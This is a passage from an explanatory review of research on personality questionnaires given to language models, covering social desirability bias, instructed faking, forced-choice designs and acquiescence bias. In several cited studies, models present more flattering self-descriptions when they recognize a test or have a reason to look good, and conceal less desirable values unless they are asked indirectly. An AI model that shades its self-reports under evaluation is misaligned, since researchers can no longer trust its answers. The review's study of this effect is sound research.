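A favorable answer can also be accurate, so the shift may not be a bias. There is some reason to doubt that the single-item answers are closer to the truth. Huang and Hadfi (2025), in *Beyond Self-Reports*, gave GPT-4o agents assigned personalities and had them rate themselves on 50 statements, one at a time. Other GPT-4o agents then talked with them in everyday scenarios and rated them. On average, these observers scored the agents 0.91 points higher on Agreeableness and 0.39 points higher on Conscientiousness than the agents scored themselves. Human raters who read the conversations ranked the agents' Agreeableness more like the observers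 did (a correlation of .85) than like the agents did (.63).

The agents' self-ratings matched their assigned personalities almost perfectly, so some agents apparently behaved more kindly than the character they had been told to play. An ordinary assistant that calls itself agreeable in a batch of twenty items may therefore be describing itself more accurately. The flattering answer looks less trustworthy for other characteristics. Ye and colleagues cite evidence that models avoid claiming less desirable values, such as hedonism, when asked directly, but reveal them when prompted indirectly.

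### A follow-up with health questionnaires

The closest follow-up is *Social Desirability Bias in Health Screening Questionnaire Responses Generated by OpenAI Models* (O'Malley, 2026). In April 2025, O'Malley tested GPT-4o, GPT-4o mini and two reasoning models, o1-mini and o1, on questionnaires about anxiety, depression, drinking and lifestyle. The prompt asked the model to imagine being a random member of the public, then presented either one item or the whole questionnaire. Each model completed 100 trials of each kind per questionnaire.

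In 14 of the 16 combinations of model and questionnaire, showing the model the whole questionnaire made its answers significantly more favorable. GPT-4o's depression score, for instance, fell from 13.5 to 7.3 out of 27. Both exceptions involved questions about drinking. GPT-4o's answers barely changed, and GPT-4o mini reported more drinking.

The table gives the range of average scores across the four models, next to published averages for people.

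| Questionnaire | Single items | Whole questionnaire | People |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anxiety (lower is better) | 13.0–15.8 | 7.6–10.1 | about 3 |
| Depression (lower is better) | 13.5–17.5 | 5.6–11.2 | about 3 |
| Drinking (lower is better) | 2.5–13.1 | 2.7–10.3 | 3.8 |
| Lifestyle (higher is better) | 59.6–64.4 | 70.8–75.2 | 73.9 |

All 14 favorable shifts also brought the model closer to the human average. The models were supposed to play an ordinary person, and ordinary people are much less anxious and depressed than the single-item answers implied. Seeing the full questionnaire may simply have helped the models play the part more realistically. O'Malley warns against formal comparisons with these averages, which come from particular groups of people, but the gaps for anxiety and depression are large. This explanation fits the Big Five experiment less well, because there the models moved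 away from the typical person. Salecha compares the change to an average person suddenly scoring in the 90th percentile for extraversion.

O'Malley acknowledges that the design can't isolate the effect of recognition, because the full questionnaire also makes the prompt longer and mixes items of different tone. Neutral answering may explain part of the result, since the single-item answers about anxiety and depression were at or slightly above the middle of the scale, but it can't explain all of it, because the answers about drinking were far from the middle. O'Malley suggests two better tests, which are hiding the items among neutral filler or comparing prompts of equal length that state or conceal the questions' purpose.

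### Where the effect stands with newer models

O'Malley's four models date from 2024. For later ones there is good evidence of favorable self-descriptions, but little on whether they depend on recognizing the test. *Effects of personality steering on cooperative behavior in large language model agents* reports GPT-5's average scores over 20 runs of a Big Five questionnaire, alongside human averages:

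| Trait | GPT-5 | People |
|---|---|---|
| Openness | 4.69 | 3.98 |
| Conscientiousness | 4.69 | 3.55 |
| Extraversion | 3.10 | 3.18 |
| Agreeableness | 4.27 | 3.66 |
| Neuroticism | 2.11 | 3.04 |

GPT-5 describes itself more favorably than people do on every trait except Extraversion, where it is about average. In the batch-size experiment, by contrast, GPT-4's Extraversion rose along with the other desirable traits. High Extraversion may no longer count as flattering for a model, or it may matter less to the impression an assistant makes.

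In *The Narcissus Hypothesis*, Cadei and Internò (2025) looked for a trend over time by combining published Big Five scores for 31 models released between 2020 and 2025 into a favorability score from 0 to 1. The score rose by 0.047 per year. Oddly, they counted Extraversion as undesirable. Recalculating from their trends for the separate traits with Extraversion as desirable gives 0.042 per year, so the choice makes little difference. A bigger problem is that the Big Five scores come from several studies that used different questionnaires. The favorability score also measures how favorably models answer overall, which could rise without models reacting more to a test.

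Tosato and colleagues came closer to repeating the original comparison by testing 23 models with and without the earlier questions and answers in context. Keeping them in context made the four largest models more consistent and the 19 smaller ones less consistent. The analysis covered only consistency, so it doesn't show whether the answers became more favorable. No one appears to have repeated the Big Five batch-size experiment on models released in 2025 or 2026.

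Newer models might recognize a personality test from a single item. Han, Song and colleagues (2025), in *Quantifying Data Contamination in Psychometric Evaluations of LLMs*, showed 21 models individual items from four questionnaires and asked which characteristic each item measured. On an accuracy measure with a maximum of 1, the models averaged .94 and GPT-5 scored 1.00, while guessing would give about .2 on the Big Five. Matching "is talkative" to Extraversion only requires understanding the words, so these scores don't prove that the models knew the items came from a test. But in one of the paper's examples, GPT-4o named the questionnaire that a single item came from.

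If a model recognizes the test from a single item, its single-item answers don't show how it would respond if it were unaware of the test. The gap between its answers to 1 item at a time and 20 at a time could then shrink even though its self-descriptions stay just as flattering. Researchers don't need the model to be unaware of the test if they keep the questions fixed and change the instructions, as *Quantifying and Mitigating Socially Desirable Responding in LLMs* (2026) does.

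## Measuring the shift by telling models to fake, and reducing it with forced choices

Researchers can tell a model outright to make a good impression, instead of waiting to see whether it recognizes a test. Psychologists have long done this with people, in a design called instructed faking. The same respondents answer a questionnaire once honestly and once while trying to look as good as possible, and the difference in scores is the faking effect. In *Quantifying and Mitigating Socially Desirable Responding in LLMs* (February 2026), Kensuke Okada, Yui Furukawa and Kyosuke Bunji applied this design to language models. They also tested whether the effect shrinks when the model has to compare two equally flattering statements, a format called desirability-matched forced choice.

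### Fifty personas, two instructions, two formats

In December 2025, Okada and colleagues tested three sizes each of GPT-5, Gemini 2.5 and Claude 4.5. Every model played the same 50 personas. To make each persona, the researchers drew five trait scores at random, correlated as in the 2010 meta-analysis of 212 human samples. They turned each score into a sentence of adjectives, strengthened or weakened by words such as "extremely" or "a bit". Because they knew each persona's intended profile, they could check how well a questionnaire recovered it.

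Each persona answered the same 60 IPIP statements in two formats. In one, the model rated single statements from 1 (very inaccurate) to 7 (very accurate). In the other, it compared the statements in 30 pairs, marking which one described it better and by how much, from 1 (the left one) to 7 (the right one), with 4 meaning "about the same". It completed both formats twice, once told to be as honest as possible and once told to present itself "in the best possible light". The wording of these instructions came from a 1997 study of faking in people.

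### The size of the faking effect

The researchers calculated the effect separately for each model, trait and format:

1. For each persona, subtract the honest score from the fake-good score.
2. Divide the mean of these changes by their standard deviation.
3. For Neuroticism, flip the sign, so that a positive number always means a more flattering score.

Here is an invented example with three personas' Neuroticism scores:

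| Persona | Honest | Fake-good | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Calm | −1.0 | −1.2 | −0.2 |
| Average | 0.0 | −0.6 | −0.6 |
| Anxious | 1.0 | 0.0 | −1.0 |

The mean change is −0.6 and the standard deviation of the changes is 0.4. Dividing gives −1.5, and flipping the sign gives an effect of 1.5.

This statistic, called *d_z*, depends on how consistent the changes are as well as how large. If all three personas had changed by almost exactly −0.1, *d_z* would be enormous. The more familiar Cohen's *d* divides by the spread of the scores themselves. The honest scores in the table have a standard deviation of 1, so the shift in the table would give a *d* of 0.6. Random error lowers *d_z* by making the changes more uneven. Adding error with a standard deviation of 0.4 to the changes above would reduce the expected *d_z* from 1.5 to about 1.06.

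### Matching the pairs

To match the statements, the researchers first needed to know how flattering each one was. They had GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro rate how desirable each characteristic is for an adult, from 1 to 9, thirty times each, and averaged the ratings. An optimization program then chose 30 pairs with the smallest possible gaps. Every trait had to appear 12 times, every combination of two traits three times, and no statement twice. The largest gap within a pair was 0.18 points and the average was 0.03. Some of the pairs:

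| First statement | Rating | Second statement | Rating |
|---|---|---|---|
| Respect others | 9.00 | Remain calm under pressure | 9.00 |
| Get chores done right away | 8.07 | Make friends easily | 8.07 |
| Believe that others have good intentions | 7.43 | Can say things beautifully | 7.62 |
| Cut others to pieces | 1.00 | Dislike myself | 1.02 |

The two models' ratings correlated at .993 with each other, and on a separate set of 100 adjectives each model's ratings correlated at .95 with human ratings. This is good evidence that the ratings reflect what people generally approve of, but weaker evidence that they are accurate for gaps as small as these, particularly at the ends of the scale. "Cut others to pieces" and "Dislike myself" are both rated at the bottom, so the scale can't show that one is worse, though most people would probably rather admit to the second. Desirability also depends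 on the setting, since a trait that is generally attractive in an adult may matter little for a particular job.

### Why counting choices isn't enough

The simplest way to score the pairs would be to give a trait one point whenever the respondent picks its more flattering side. Each pair would add exactly one point, so everyone's five scores would total 30. Psychologists call scores with a fixed total like this ipsative. A respondent with 9 points for Agreeableness and 4 for Extraversion would be more agreeable than extraverted by their own account, but the scores wouldn't show whether they are more agreeable than a respondent with 7 points for Agreeableness.

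Ipsative scores would also hide a general evaluative factor. When five scores must add up to a constant, one can rise only if others fall, so if their variances are equal, their average correlation must be −.25. Real forced-choice tests are often less ipsative than this. *It's All Relative*, a meta-analysis of 49 samples with matched tests in both formats, found that trait correlations were meaningfully lower in the forced-choice versions, but the degree of ipsativity varied considerably.

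Okada and colleagues avoided counting by using an item response model, which estimates traits from the probability of each answer. It assumes that every statement appeals to a respondent in proportion to the trait it measures, and that the answer depends on the difference between the two appeals:

preference for the right statement = (strength_R × trait_R − strength_L × trait_L) / √2

A statement's strength measures how closely it reflects its trait, and is negative for reverse-keyed statements. Six thresholds for each pair convert the preference into an answer from 1 to 7. The researchers estimated the strengths, thresholds and traits together from all the answers, pooling the nine models and both instructions. The five trait scores don't have to add up to a constant, so the researchers could compare them across personas and models. They scored the single ratings with a similar item response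 model.

### Large shifts on ratings, small ones on pairs

The fake-good instruction made every model describe itself more favorably on all five traits when it answered on rating scales. The effects were much smaller with matched pairs and often close to zero, though some models still shifted noticeably.

Okada and colleagues advise against using scores from a format whose average effect exceeds 0.5, which ruled out the rating scale for most of the models. Switching to pairs reduced the average effect for every model, usually to between negligible and moderate. The models that had shifted most on ratings showed the largest reductions, which is almost inevitable when most of the shifts on pairs are small.

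However, the forced choices captured the personas less accurately. Under honest instructions, trait estimates from pairs generally correlated less with the intended profiles than estimates from ratings did, though the correlations stayed above .50 for most models. Part of this difference may come from having less data, because 60 statements give 60 ratings but only 30 comparisons. Having fewer answers could also explain some of the apparent resistance to faking, if it made the changes noisier and so lowered *d_z*.

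The benchmark for people comes from Speer, Wegmeyer and colleagues (2023), in *Comparing Forced-Choice and Single-Stimulus Personality Scores on a Level Playing Field*. They pooled only studies that had matched tests in both formats:

| Faking effect in people (*d*) | Single statements | Forced choice |
|---|---|---|
| All traits | .75 | .41 |
| Traits desirable in the particular context | .99 | .61 |

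Forced choice therefore removed a little under half of the effect in people, apparently much less than in the models. Okada and colleagues point out that this comparison is loose, because the human studies used many different questionnaires and did not always match statements on desirability. They also describe the models' shifts on ratings as similar in size to human ones, but the human figures may be ordinary *d* values, which are on a different scale from *d_z*. In the invented example above, the same shift was 0.6 on one scale and 1.5 on the other. A fair test would give people and models the same pairs and score them in the same way.

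### What matched pairs cannot register

In all 30 pairs, either both statements describe a desirable level of their trait or both describe an undesirable one, which matching on desirability almost guarantees. This makes the pairs hard to fake, but it also means they barely measure how favorable a respondent is overall.

If the statements "Respect others" and "Remain calm under pressure" have equal strength, a persona who is average in both Agreeableness and Emotional Stability finds them equally accurate and answers 4. A persona who is far above average in both traits also answers 4, although on a rating scale it would agree with both statements more strongly than the first persona. The item response model can recover some of this difference from pairs with unequal strengths, but it can recover little if the strengths are similar.

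Good recovery of the personas doesn't rule this out. The desirable traits in the population of personas correlate at .31 on average, so a persona's overall favorability accounts for (1 + 4 × .31) / 5, or about 45%, of the variance in the five traits. A questionnaire that measured the other 55% perfectly but didn't measure overall favorability at all would still correlate with the intended scores at about √.55, or .74, which is above the .70 that Okada and colleagues require for strong recovery.

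The small effects on pairs are therefore ambiguous. The models may have found no more flattering answer and given the persona's honest one, or they may have made the persona look better on every trait by a similar amount, as they did on the rating scales, which the pairs could not show. In either case, the format protects comparisons between traits, such as whether a persona is more conscientious than agreeable. But it is poorly suited to testing whether models differ along one good-versus-bad dimension, because weak correlations between traits could come from the matching.

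Test designers can recover the overall level by pairing a flattering statement with an unflattering one, but this makes the better-looking answer obvious. *Mix-Keying or Desirability-Matching in the Construction of Forced-Choice Measures?* compares this approach with pairing equally desirable statements in human tests.

### Faking on request and faking unasked

Instructed faking measures how much a model can fake when told to. A model that follows instructions well should show a large effect even if it never flatters itself otherwise, so the effect is little evidence about the unprompted shift in the batch-size experiment. The method can also miss a bias that is present in both conditions. If a model makes every persona a little too pleasant even under the honest instruction, subtracting one condition from the other removes that bias. Comparing the answers with the intended profiles wouldn't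 reveal it either, because a shift shared by all personas doesn't affect correlations.

In *Faking Good and Faking Bad in LLMs*, Popa, Cola and colleagues (2026) gave models a reason to look good or bad without telling them to, which is closer to unprompted faking. They tested seven models, including GPT-4.1, Grok 4.3 and DeepSeek-V3.2, on scenario questions about Machiavellianism, narcissism and psychopathy. In the baseline prompt, they told the models that the answers were private and that nobody would judge them. In the fake-good prompts, they said only that the answers would count toward a job at a psychological treatment center or toward a court's evaluation.

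Most models gave lower scores on these undesirable traits in the fake-good conditions, even without being told to fake, and the job scenario usually had more effect than the court scenario. Telling models outright to look bad had a much stronger effect than implying that looking bad would help them, so how explicit the prompt is matters at least in that direction. The baseline promised privacy, which could have made models more willing to admit to bad traits, so the job and court scenarios may account for only part of the difference.

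Models may also fake differently from people. *The Average Patient* (2026) compared 17 models with people told to feign illness on a checklist of post-traumatic stress symptoms. The people did not raise their total scores, whereas 15 of the 17 models raised both their totals and their share of "extremely" answers. A classifier could tell 16 of the models from genuine patients but did no better than chance on the human feigners, although the samples of genuine patients were small. The study tested faking bad, and exaggeration may be less of a problem when a model fakes good. But if models exaggerate more than people do when told to fake, a large effect of the instruction may partly reflect how literally they take it.

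### Forced choice without an instruction to fake

Li, Shi and colleagues (2025), in *Decoding LLM Personality Measurement*, gave six models a forced-choice test without personas or faking instructions. Each model ranked three statements at a time, each about a different trait, by how well they fit its "nature as an AI". The three statements could differ in desirability by up to two points on a ten-point scale, a far looser match than Okada and colleagues achieved, so a model could often still pick the most flattering one.

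On rating scales, the models scored almost equally high on Conscientiousness and Agreeableness. When they had to rank statements instead, Conscientiousness was clearly ahead in most models and Extraversion fell much lower. Li and colleagues suggest that the low Extraversion is closer to what the models are really like, since they have no need for parties or friends. But the test gave each statement 1, 0 or −1 points according to its rank, reversed for reverse-keyed statements. When the statements in a block are about equally flattering, raising one trait's score lowers another's. The low score shows that the models ranked other statements as more fitting, but not how extraverted they are compared with anyone else.

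The study also reports that forced choice was more consistent than ratings, with scores of .78 to .93 against .33 to .85, but the two sets of scores measure different things. The ratings index compares a model's average on forward-keyed and reverse-keyed items, so a model that answered 4 to everything would score a perfect 1. The forced-choice index measures how often a model ranks two statements the same way when their order on the page changes. It cannot fall below .5, and a model ranking at random would average about .66, so GLM-4-9B's .78 is not far above chance.

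When a model compares statements, their order can influence its answer. Li and colleagues therefore presented every block in all six orders, and Okada and colleagues randomized which statement appeared on the left. *GYROval* (2026), a benchmark of cultural values, reviews the wider evidence on models choosing from fixed options and finds it mixed. In one study it cites, the models' survey answers looked close to random after researchers corrected for the order and labels of the options.

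Whether a model chooses between options or rates them may matter less when it isn't under pressure to look good. *Emotional Labor Strategy Preferences in LLM Personas* tested both formats with GPT-5.4 playing 50 characters in 500 scenarios. The model first chose one of three ways of handling emotions at work, then rated all three from 1 to 5. The links between the characters' Big Five traits and their strategies stayed largely the same. In both formats, for instance, more conscientious characters were less inclined to express what they genuinely felt, with a correlation of −.52 on the ratings. The three options were strategies, not statements matched on desirability, so the result doesn't test the matching, but it suggests that forced choices can preserve the differences between the characters a model plays.

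## Telling desirable answers apart from a habit of agreeing

A model that answers 5 to "Have a soft heart" may be choosing the answer that looks good, or it may answer 5 to almost everything. This second habit is a directional response bias, a tendency to answer toward one end of the scale regardless of the item's content. A bias toward agreeing is called acquiescence, and it is so common in people that *Random intercept EFA of personality scales* treats "directional response bias" as another name for it. But a model can also lean toward disagreeing. Both choosing answers that look good and a directional bias can make trait scores correlate across models, so a researcher who finds a correlation has to work out which one produced it.

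### Three effects on a trait score

A model's score on a trait can be thought of as a sum of four parts:

score = own level + c + d × s + w × b

- The own level is whatever is particular to this model and this trait.
- c is a favorable shift that all models share.
- s is how much more favorably than average this model answers, and d is +1 for a desirable trait and −1 for Neuroticism.
- b is the model's directional bias, and w is the share of forward-keyed items minus the share of reverse-keyed ones. It is +1 if every item is forward-keyed and 0 if the scale is balanced.

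If the own levels, s and b have nothing to do with one another, the covariance between two trait scores across models is

d₁ × d₂ × variance of s + w₁ × w₂ × variance of b

The shared shift c drops out because it doesn't change any model's distance from the average. Differences in s produce a general evaluative factor, as in the s × d model of human ratings. Differences in b can also create a common dimension when the scales are unbalanced, but that dimension runs from yes to no instead of from good to bad.

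Kriegmair and Wulff (2026), in *Machine individuality*, separated similar components in word ratings. Ten models with publicly available weights rated over 100,000 words on 14 properties, such as how concrete, exciting or moral they are. On average, 32% of the variance was common to all the models (the paper calls this part "trait"), and 17% came from judgments particular to one model and one word. A separate component captured each model's general tendency to rate high or low.

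A model with a high s would rate good words higher and bad words lower than other models do, so differences in s would belong to the part particular to a model and a word. For valence (how positive a word is), that part was only 4.8%, the lowest of all the properties. The models therefore largely agree about what is good, but they might still differ in how much of it they claim for themselves, which word ratings can't show.

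### The sign test

Neuroticism scores can distinguish a habit of agreeing from a tendency to give desirable answers. On a questionnaire with only forward-keyed items, a model that agrees with everything scores high on all five traits, while a model that answers favorably scores low on Neuroticism and high on the other four. A positive correlation between Neuroticism and the other traits therefore points to agreeing, and a negative one points to desirability.

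The two can also occur together. This invented example gives the covariances when s has a variance of .09 and b has a variance of .25:

| Pair of traits | All items forward-keyed | Balanced keying |
|---|---|---|
| Agreeableness and Conscientiousness | .09 + .25 = .34 | .09 |
| Agreeableness and Neuroticism | −.09 + .25 = .16 | −.09 |

The models differ in how favorably they answer, but they differ more in how readily they agree with items. On the forward-keyed questionnaire, this hides the differences in favorability, and Neuroticism rises with Agreeableness. If the models varied equally in both tendencies, the covariance between these traits would be zero. A positive or zero correlation therefore doesn't rule out an evaluative factor unless the scales are balanced between forward- and reverse-keyed items.

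The test fails on a questionnaire that measures Emotional Stability with forward-keyed items like "Am relaxed most of the time", because agreeing then raises all five desirable scores, just as giving desirable answers does.

Research on people supports these predictions about agreeing. *Factorial structure of Individual Work Performance Questionnaire (Version 1.0) revisited* notes that agreeing inflates the relationships between constructs measured with positively worded items. In *Controlling for Response Biases in Self-Report Scales*, Kreitchmann, Abad and colleagues (2019) fitted a Big Five model to the answers of Spanish psychology students, with one extra factor for agreeing and another for desirability. The desirability factor apparently absorbed part of Agreeableness, so a statistical correction for desirability can also remove some of the trait.

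Balanced keying is simpler, but it offsets agreeing only in the scale scores. *A validation of the Japanese adaptation of the Big Five Inventory-2* explains that agreeing still affects the individual items, where the analysis needed a separate factor for it. A factor analysis of single items can therefore find a yes-versus-no dimension even on a balanced questionnaire. The offset is also unlikely to be perfect. *Measuring single constructs by single items* points out that agreeing would have to affect forward-keyed and reverse-keyed items equally, although many reverse-keyed items contain a negation.

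In *An LLM-Native Psychometric Instrument Reveals a Self-Report--Behavior Gap Across 25 Models*, Llama 4 Maverick ranked near the top on Neuroticism and near the bottom on Agreeableness. This looks more like an unflattering self-description than a habit of agreeing, but one model's scores can't establish a correlation, and the model may just have unusual levels of both traits.

### Splitting an answer into trait and bias

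Balanced keying cancels the bias but doesn't measure it. A researcher can measure it by comparing a model's answers to forward-keyed and reverse-keyed items. Plisiecki and colleagues, for example, included "I am feeling anxious" and "I am feeling relaxed" in their questionnaire for models. A model that agrees with both is probably not responding to the content.

Meyer, Garcia and Wulff (2026), in *Apparent Psychological Profiles of Large Language Models are Largely a Measurement Artifact*, turned this comparison into a formal model:

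answer = midpoint + keying × (trait − midpoint) + bias + noise

Keying is +1 for a forward-keyed item and −1 for a reverse-keyed one. On a scale from 1 to 5 the midpoint is 3. Averaging over many items removes most of the noise, which leaves

forward average = trait + bias

reverse average = 6 − trait + bias

Subtracting the reverse average from the forward average eliminates the bias, and adding the two eliminates the trait. Solving for each gives

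trait = 3 + (forward average − reverse average) / 2

bias = (forward average + reverse average) / 2 − 3

Here are two models' invented answers to one forward-keyed and one reverse-keyed Neuroticism item:

| | "I worry about things" | "I keep my cool" | Trait | Bias |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model A | 4 | 4 | 3 | 1 |
| Model B | 2 | 4 | 2 | 0 |

Model A agrees both that it worries and that it keeps its cool. These answers contradict each other, so the method gives it a neutral trait score and counts the agreement as bias. Model B's answers are consistent, so the method scores its self-description as fairly calm.

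Model A's measured personality also depends on which items a researcher uses. Model A scores 4 on the forward-keyed item alone, which looks anxious, and 6 − 4 = 2 on the reverse-keyed item alone, which looks calm. Model B scores 2 either way. Meyer and colleagues warn that researchers could manufacture a profile by choosing items this way. In the batch-size experiment by Salecha and colleagues, GPT-4's favorable shift fell by about half when every item was reverse-keyed.

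### What varies between 56 models

Meyer and colleagues gave a 300-item Big Five questionnaire with nearly balanced keying to 56 aligned models, 46 with public weights and 10 proprietary. They presented each item in a fresh chat at temperature 0. For comparison, they used an existing data set of 20,993 people who had answered the same questionnaire.

For each trait, they then correlated the forward average with the reverse average across respondents. By the equations above, the covariance of these two averages is the variance of the bias minus the variance of the trait. The correlation is therefore negative if respondents differ mainly in the trait and positive if they differ mainly in bias.

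| Trait | 56 models | 51 models that varied their answers | People |
|---|---|---|---|
| Openness | +.73 | +.63 | −.73 |
| Conscientiousness | +.64 | +.57 | −.74 |
| Extraversion | +.81 | +.74 | −.75 |
| Agreeableness | +.61 | +.55 | −.69 |
| Neuroticism | +.68 | +.59 | −.82 |

People who agree that they worry tend to disagree that they stay calm, whereas models that agree with one of these statements tend to agree with the other.

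If noise is negligible, adding 1 to the correlation and dividing by 2 gives the share of systematic variance that comes from bias. For Conscientiousness, this is (1 + .64) / 2, or 82%, in models and 13% in people. Across the five traits, bias accounts for 81% to 90% of the variance between models and 9% to 16% between people. Five models gave the same number for every item, but dropping them only lowers the range for models to about 78% to 87%.

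However, a model that misreads reverse-keyed items as forward-keyed could also look biased. If it is calm, it answers 2 to both "I worry about things" and "I keep my cool". An anxious model with the same problem answers 4 to both. The method gives both models a trait score of 3, with biases of −1 and +1, so it counts a real difference in the trait as bias.

In *Probable but Not Valid*, Lukauskas and Šarkauskaitė (2026) suspect such misreading in several "decision models", which return a probability for each point on the scale instead of writing text. When playing Lithuanian employees, Microsoft-Decision-1 averaged 3.86 on "I usually resist new ideas", while the real employees averaged 1.86. But misread negations don't seem to explain the Big Five result. When Meyer and colleagues kept only the reverse-keyed items without negation, the correlations changed by between −.03 and +.08.

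Some models lean toward the low end of the scale, so the bias is more than a habit of agreeing. The 47 text-writing models that Lukauskas and Šarkauskaitė tested leaned only slightly toward agreeing, with a median 0.21 human standard deviations above that of the employees.

Braun (2025), in *Acquiescence Bias in Large Language Models*, found a bias toward the word "no". Five models answered questions about legal texts, either by choosing between two options such as "Valid" and "Void" or by answering a yes-or-no question such as "Is this clause valid?" In English, the yes-or-no version produced 31% to 203% more "no" answers than the equivalent option received. Four of the five models still gave more "no" answers when the question began "Do you disagree", although "no" then meant agreeing. German and Polish showed no clear pattern, and legal questions differ greatly from self-description, but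 the result shows that a bias toward one response need not be a bias toward agreeing or disagreeing.

### Consistent answers without a trait

A directional bias can also make a scale look reliable. Suppose four items measure only this bias, and the raw answers to any two correlate at .6. If all four are forward-keyed, Cronbach's alpha is .86, which most researchers would consider good. If two are reverse-keyed, flipping their answers before scoring turns four of the six correlations into −.6. The average correlation falls to −.2, and alpha becomes negative.

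Meyer and colleagues found this pattern across 29 instruments. Five were the Big Five scales, and the other 24 measured willingness to take risks through questionnaires or choices such as lotteries. In the choice tasks, reversing an item meant changing which of the two options was risky. The larger an instrument's share of reversed items, the less the models' answers to its items correlated. Across instruments, these two quantities correlated at −.95 in models and −.41 in people.

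The models reached alphas of .85 to .96 on instruments with few or no reversed items, but their answers hardly correlated on balanced ones, and alpha fell to −.52 on one task. The negative correlation between the share of reversed items and alpha remained strong, between −.83 and −.95, in all ten combinations of prompt and scoring method the researchers tried.

Psychologists argued about a similar finding in people more than sixty years ago. In *Acquiescence and the Factorial Interpretation of the MMPI*, Jackson and Messick (1960) reviewed factor analyses of the Minnesota Multiphasic Personality Inventory, a true-or-false questionnaire. A scale's loading on the largest factor correlated strongly with the share of its items for which "true" raised the score, with four correlations above .85. They concluded that acquiescence, a habit of agreeing, was a major source of variance. In *Acquiescence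 and Desirability as Response Determinants on the MMPI*, they described new scales they had built to separate acquiescence from desirability, with random content and systematically different levels of desirability.

Dicken (1967), in *'Acquiescence' in the MMPI*, replied that item content and keying were strikingly related in the pool from which the questionnaire's items came. Scales with many items keyed "true" also asked about different things than scales with few, so the apparent effect of acquiescence was at least partly an artifact.

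The same objection applies to some extent to the −.95, because the Big Five scales were all nearly balanced and the one-directional instruments all measured risk-taking. But people answered the same instruments and showed a much weaker link, so differences in content alone could explain the −.95 only if they affected models far more than people. The positive correlations between forward and reverse averages don't depend on comparing instruments.

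### Whether desirability can hide in the trait scores

Meyer and colleagues argue that their result isn't due to social desirability. A model whose answers present it as calm disagrees with "I worry about things" and agrees with "I keep my cool". The method counts the difference between these two answers as trait, and trait accounts for little of the variance between models.

This argument works for differences in how favorably models answer, but not for a favorable shift they all share. The following three invented models all have the same flattering trait score and differ only in bias:

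| Neuroticism | Trait | Bias | Forward average | Reverse average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model C | 2 | −1 | 1 | 3 |
| Model D | 2 | 0 | 2 | 4 |
| Model E | 2 | +1 | 3 | 5 |

The forward and reverse averages correlate perfectly, so the method attributes 100% of the variance to bias, even though every model describes itself as a full point calmer than the midpoint. A bias share of 81% to 90% therefore doesn't rule out a large shift shared by all the models.

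The models' actual trait scores cluster near the midpoint, which suggests that the shared shift in this study was modest. But a model that gives every item the same answer also gets a trait score of exactly 3, the midpoint, and several small models did this. The study also presented each item in its own chat, and GPT-4's Neuroticism score in the batch-size experiment had been closest to neutral under that condition. The models might have described themselves more favorably if they had seen the whole questionnaire.

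The argument also depends on forward-keyed and reverse-keyed items being equally sensitive to desirability. If desirability lowers the answer to "I worry about things" by 0.5 points but raises the answer to "I keep my cool" by 1 point, the trait estimate falls by 0.75 and the estimate of agreement bias rises by 0.25, so part of the desirability effect is counted as agreement bias. Using about 30 items of each kind should reduce this problem, but only if the mismatches don't all run in the same direction.

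The choice of models also matters. The 46 models with public weights had between 1 billion and 70 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers in a model), with a median of only 7.5 billion. The larger ones were only slightly less biased, and the difference was not statistically significant for any trait.

Proprietary models were less biased than other models, with a mean absolute bias of 0.23 compared with 0.48 across the 14 instruments that allowed the comparison. The human figure was 0.09, but it understates how biased individuals are because the researchers averaged people's answers before calculating the bias, so opposite leanings cancelled out. Compared with the median individual, proprietary models were about as biased on Agreeableness and Conscientiousness and about twice as biased on Openness and Extraversion.

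Even a moderate reduction in bias can considerably lower its share of the variance, because variance depends on the square of the differences. If bias accounts for 85% of the variance, halving every model's bias cuts the variance from bias to a quarter and its share to 59%, provided the trait differences stay the same. The forward and reverse averages of the ten proprietary models correlated more weakly than those of the other models, though still positively. Ten models are too few for a good estimate, so the 81% to 90% range mainly describes small models with public weights.

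The remaining 10% to 19% could still contain a general evaluative factor. Meyer and colleagues compared forward-keyed and reverse-keyed items within one trait at a time, which can't show whether the trait differences run along five dimensions or one. Showing that would require correlating the bias-free scores across traits. Sühr and colleagues also question whether questionnaires built for people are valid for language models at all, and that doubt would remain even with the bias removed.

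## Whether the Big Five collapse into one dimension across models, and what alignment training contributes

Two studies from 2026 found that a single dimension accounted for many of the differences between models. A third, which used questions written for language models, found five dimensions. Only the first, *Personality Without Persons* by Zierahn and colleagues, used a Big Five questionnaire on its own. It tested 244 models from 49 families.

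The researchers first checked whether the items of five Big Five questionnaires suit a language model. The original items, written for people, did not suit one, but adapted items could. They then gave the best questionnaire to all 244 models. Four of the five traits merged into one, with correlations of .92 or more. Differences between models made up only 3% of the total variance in scores.

### Which traits merged

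The sign of Neuroticism can help to show whether the traits merged through favorable answering or through a habit of agreeing, provided that the keying of the questionnaire is known. The study's abstract gives neither, and it doesn't name the trait that stayed apart, so the result has several possible readings:

| Traits that merged | Neuroticism | Likely reading |
|---|---|---|
| Neuroticism and three others | falls as the others rise | Models differ in how favorably they answer |
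| Neuroticism and three others | rises with the others | Models differ in how readily they agree, and most items are forward-keyed |
| All except Neuroticism | unrelated to the others | With balanced keying, favorable answering that doesn't extend to calmness; with mostly forward-keyed items, agreeing and favorable answering may cancel out |

The reported positive correlations don't rule out the first row, because researchers often reverse-score Neuroticism as Emotional Stability before analyzing the data.

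Extraversion is plausibly the trait that varied independently of the others. *LLMs Aren't Human* (Zierahn, Cachero and colleagues, 2026) reviewed previous Big Five results for language models and found that most studies reported high Openness, Conscientiousness and Agreeableness and low Neuroticism, but that results for Extraversion were mixed. However, the review mainly concerns average scores, and a trait on which every model scores high could still be the one that varies independently.

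The review also treats this common profile as evidence that models don't differ much, but models can share the profile and still differ. Every model could score above 4 on Agreeableness, for example, while some score 4.1 and others 4.9. The 3% figure is much better evidence because it measures the differences directly.

The calm profile has exceptions too. Fedorinina, Fattakhova and colleagues (2026), in *Is your LLM an Agressive Narcissist with Depression?*, gave 22 models 11 psychological questionnaires in Russian and found high neuroticism in almost all of them. The prompt contained the full questionnaire, which had lowered GPT-4's Neuroticism in the batch-size experiment by Salecha and colleagues. The language or the scoring may explain the difference. The researchers rescaled every trait to 0–100 and looked for each model's highest scores, so a trait could rank high within a model without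 being high by human standards.

### What 3% of the variance means for a single model

Suppose scores on a five-point scale have a total standard deviation of 1 point. If differences between models make up 3% of the variance, the standard deviation between models is √.03, or 0.17 points. About 95% of models would then score within 0.34 points of the average on any trait.

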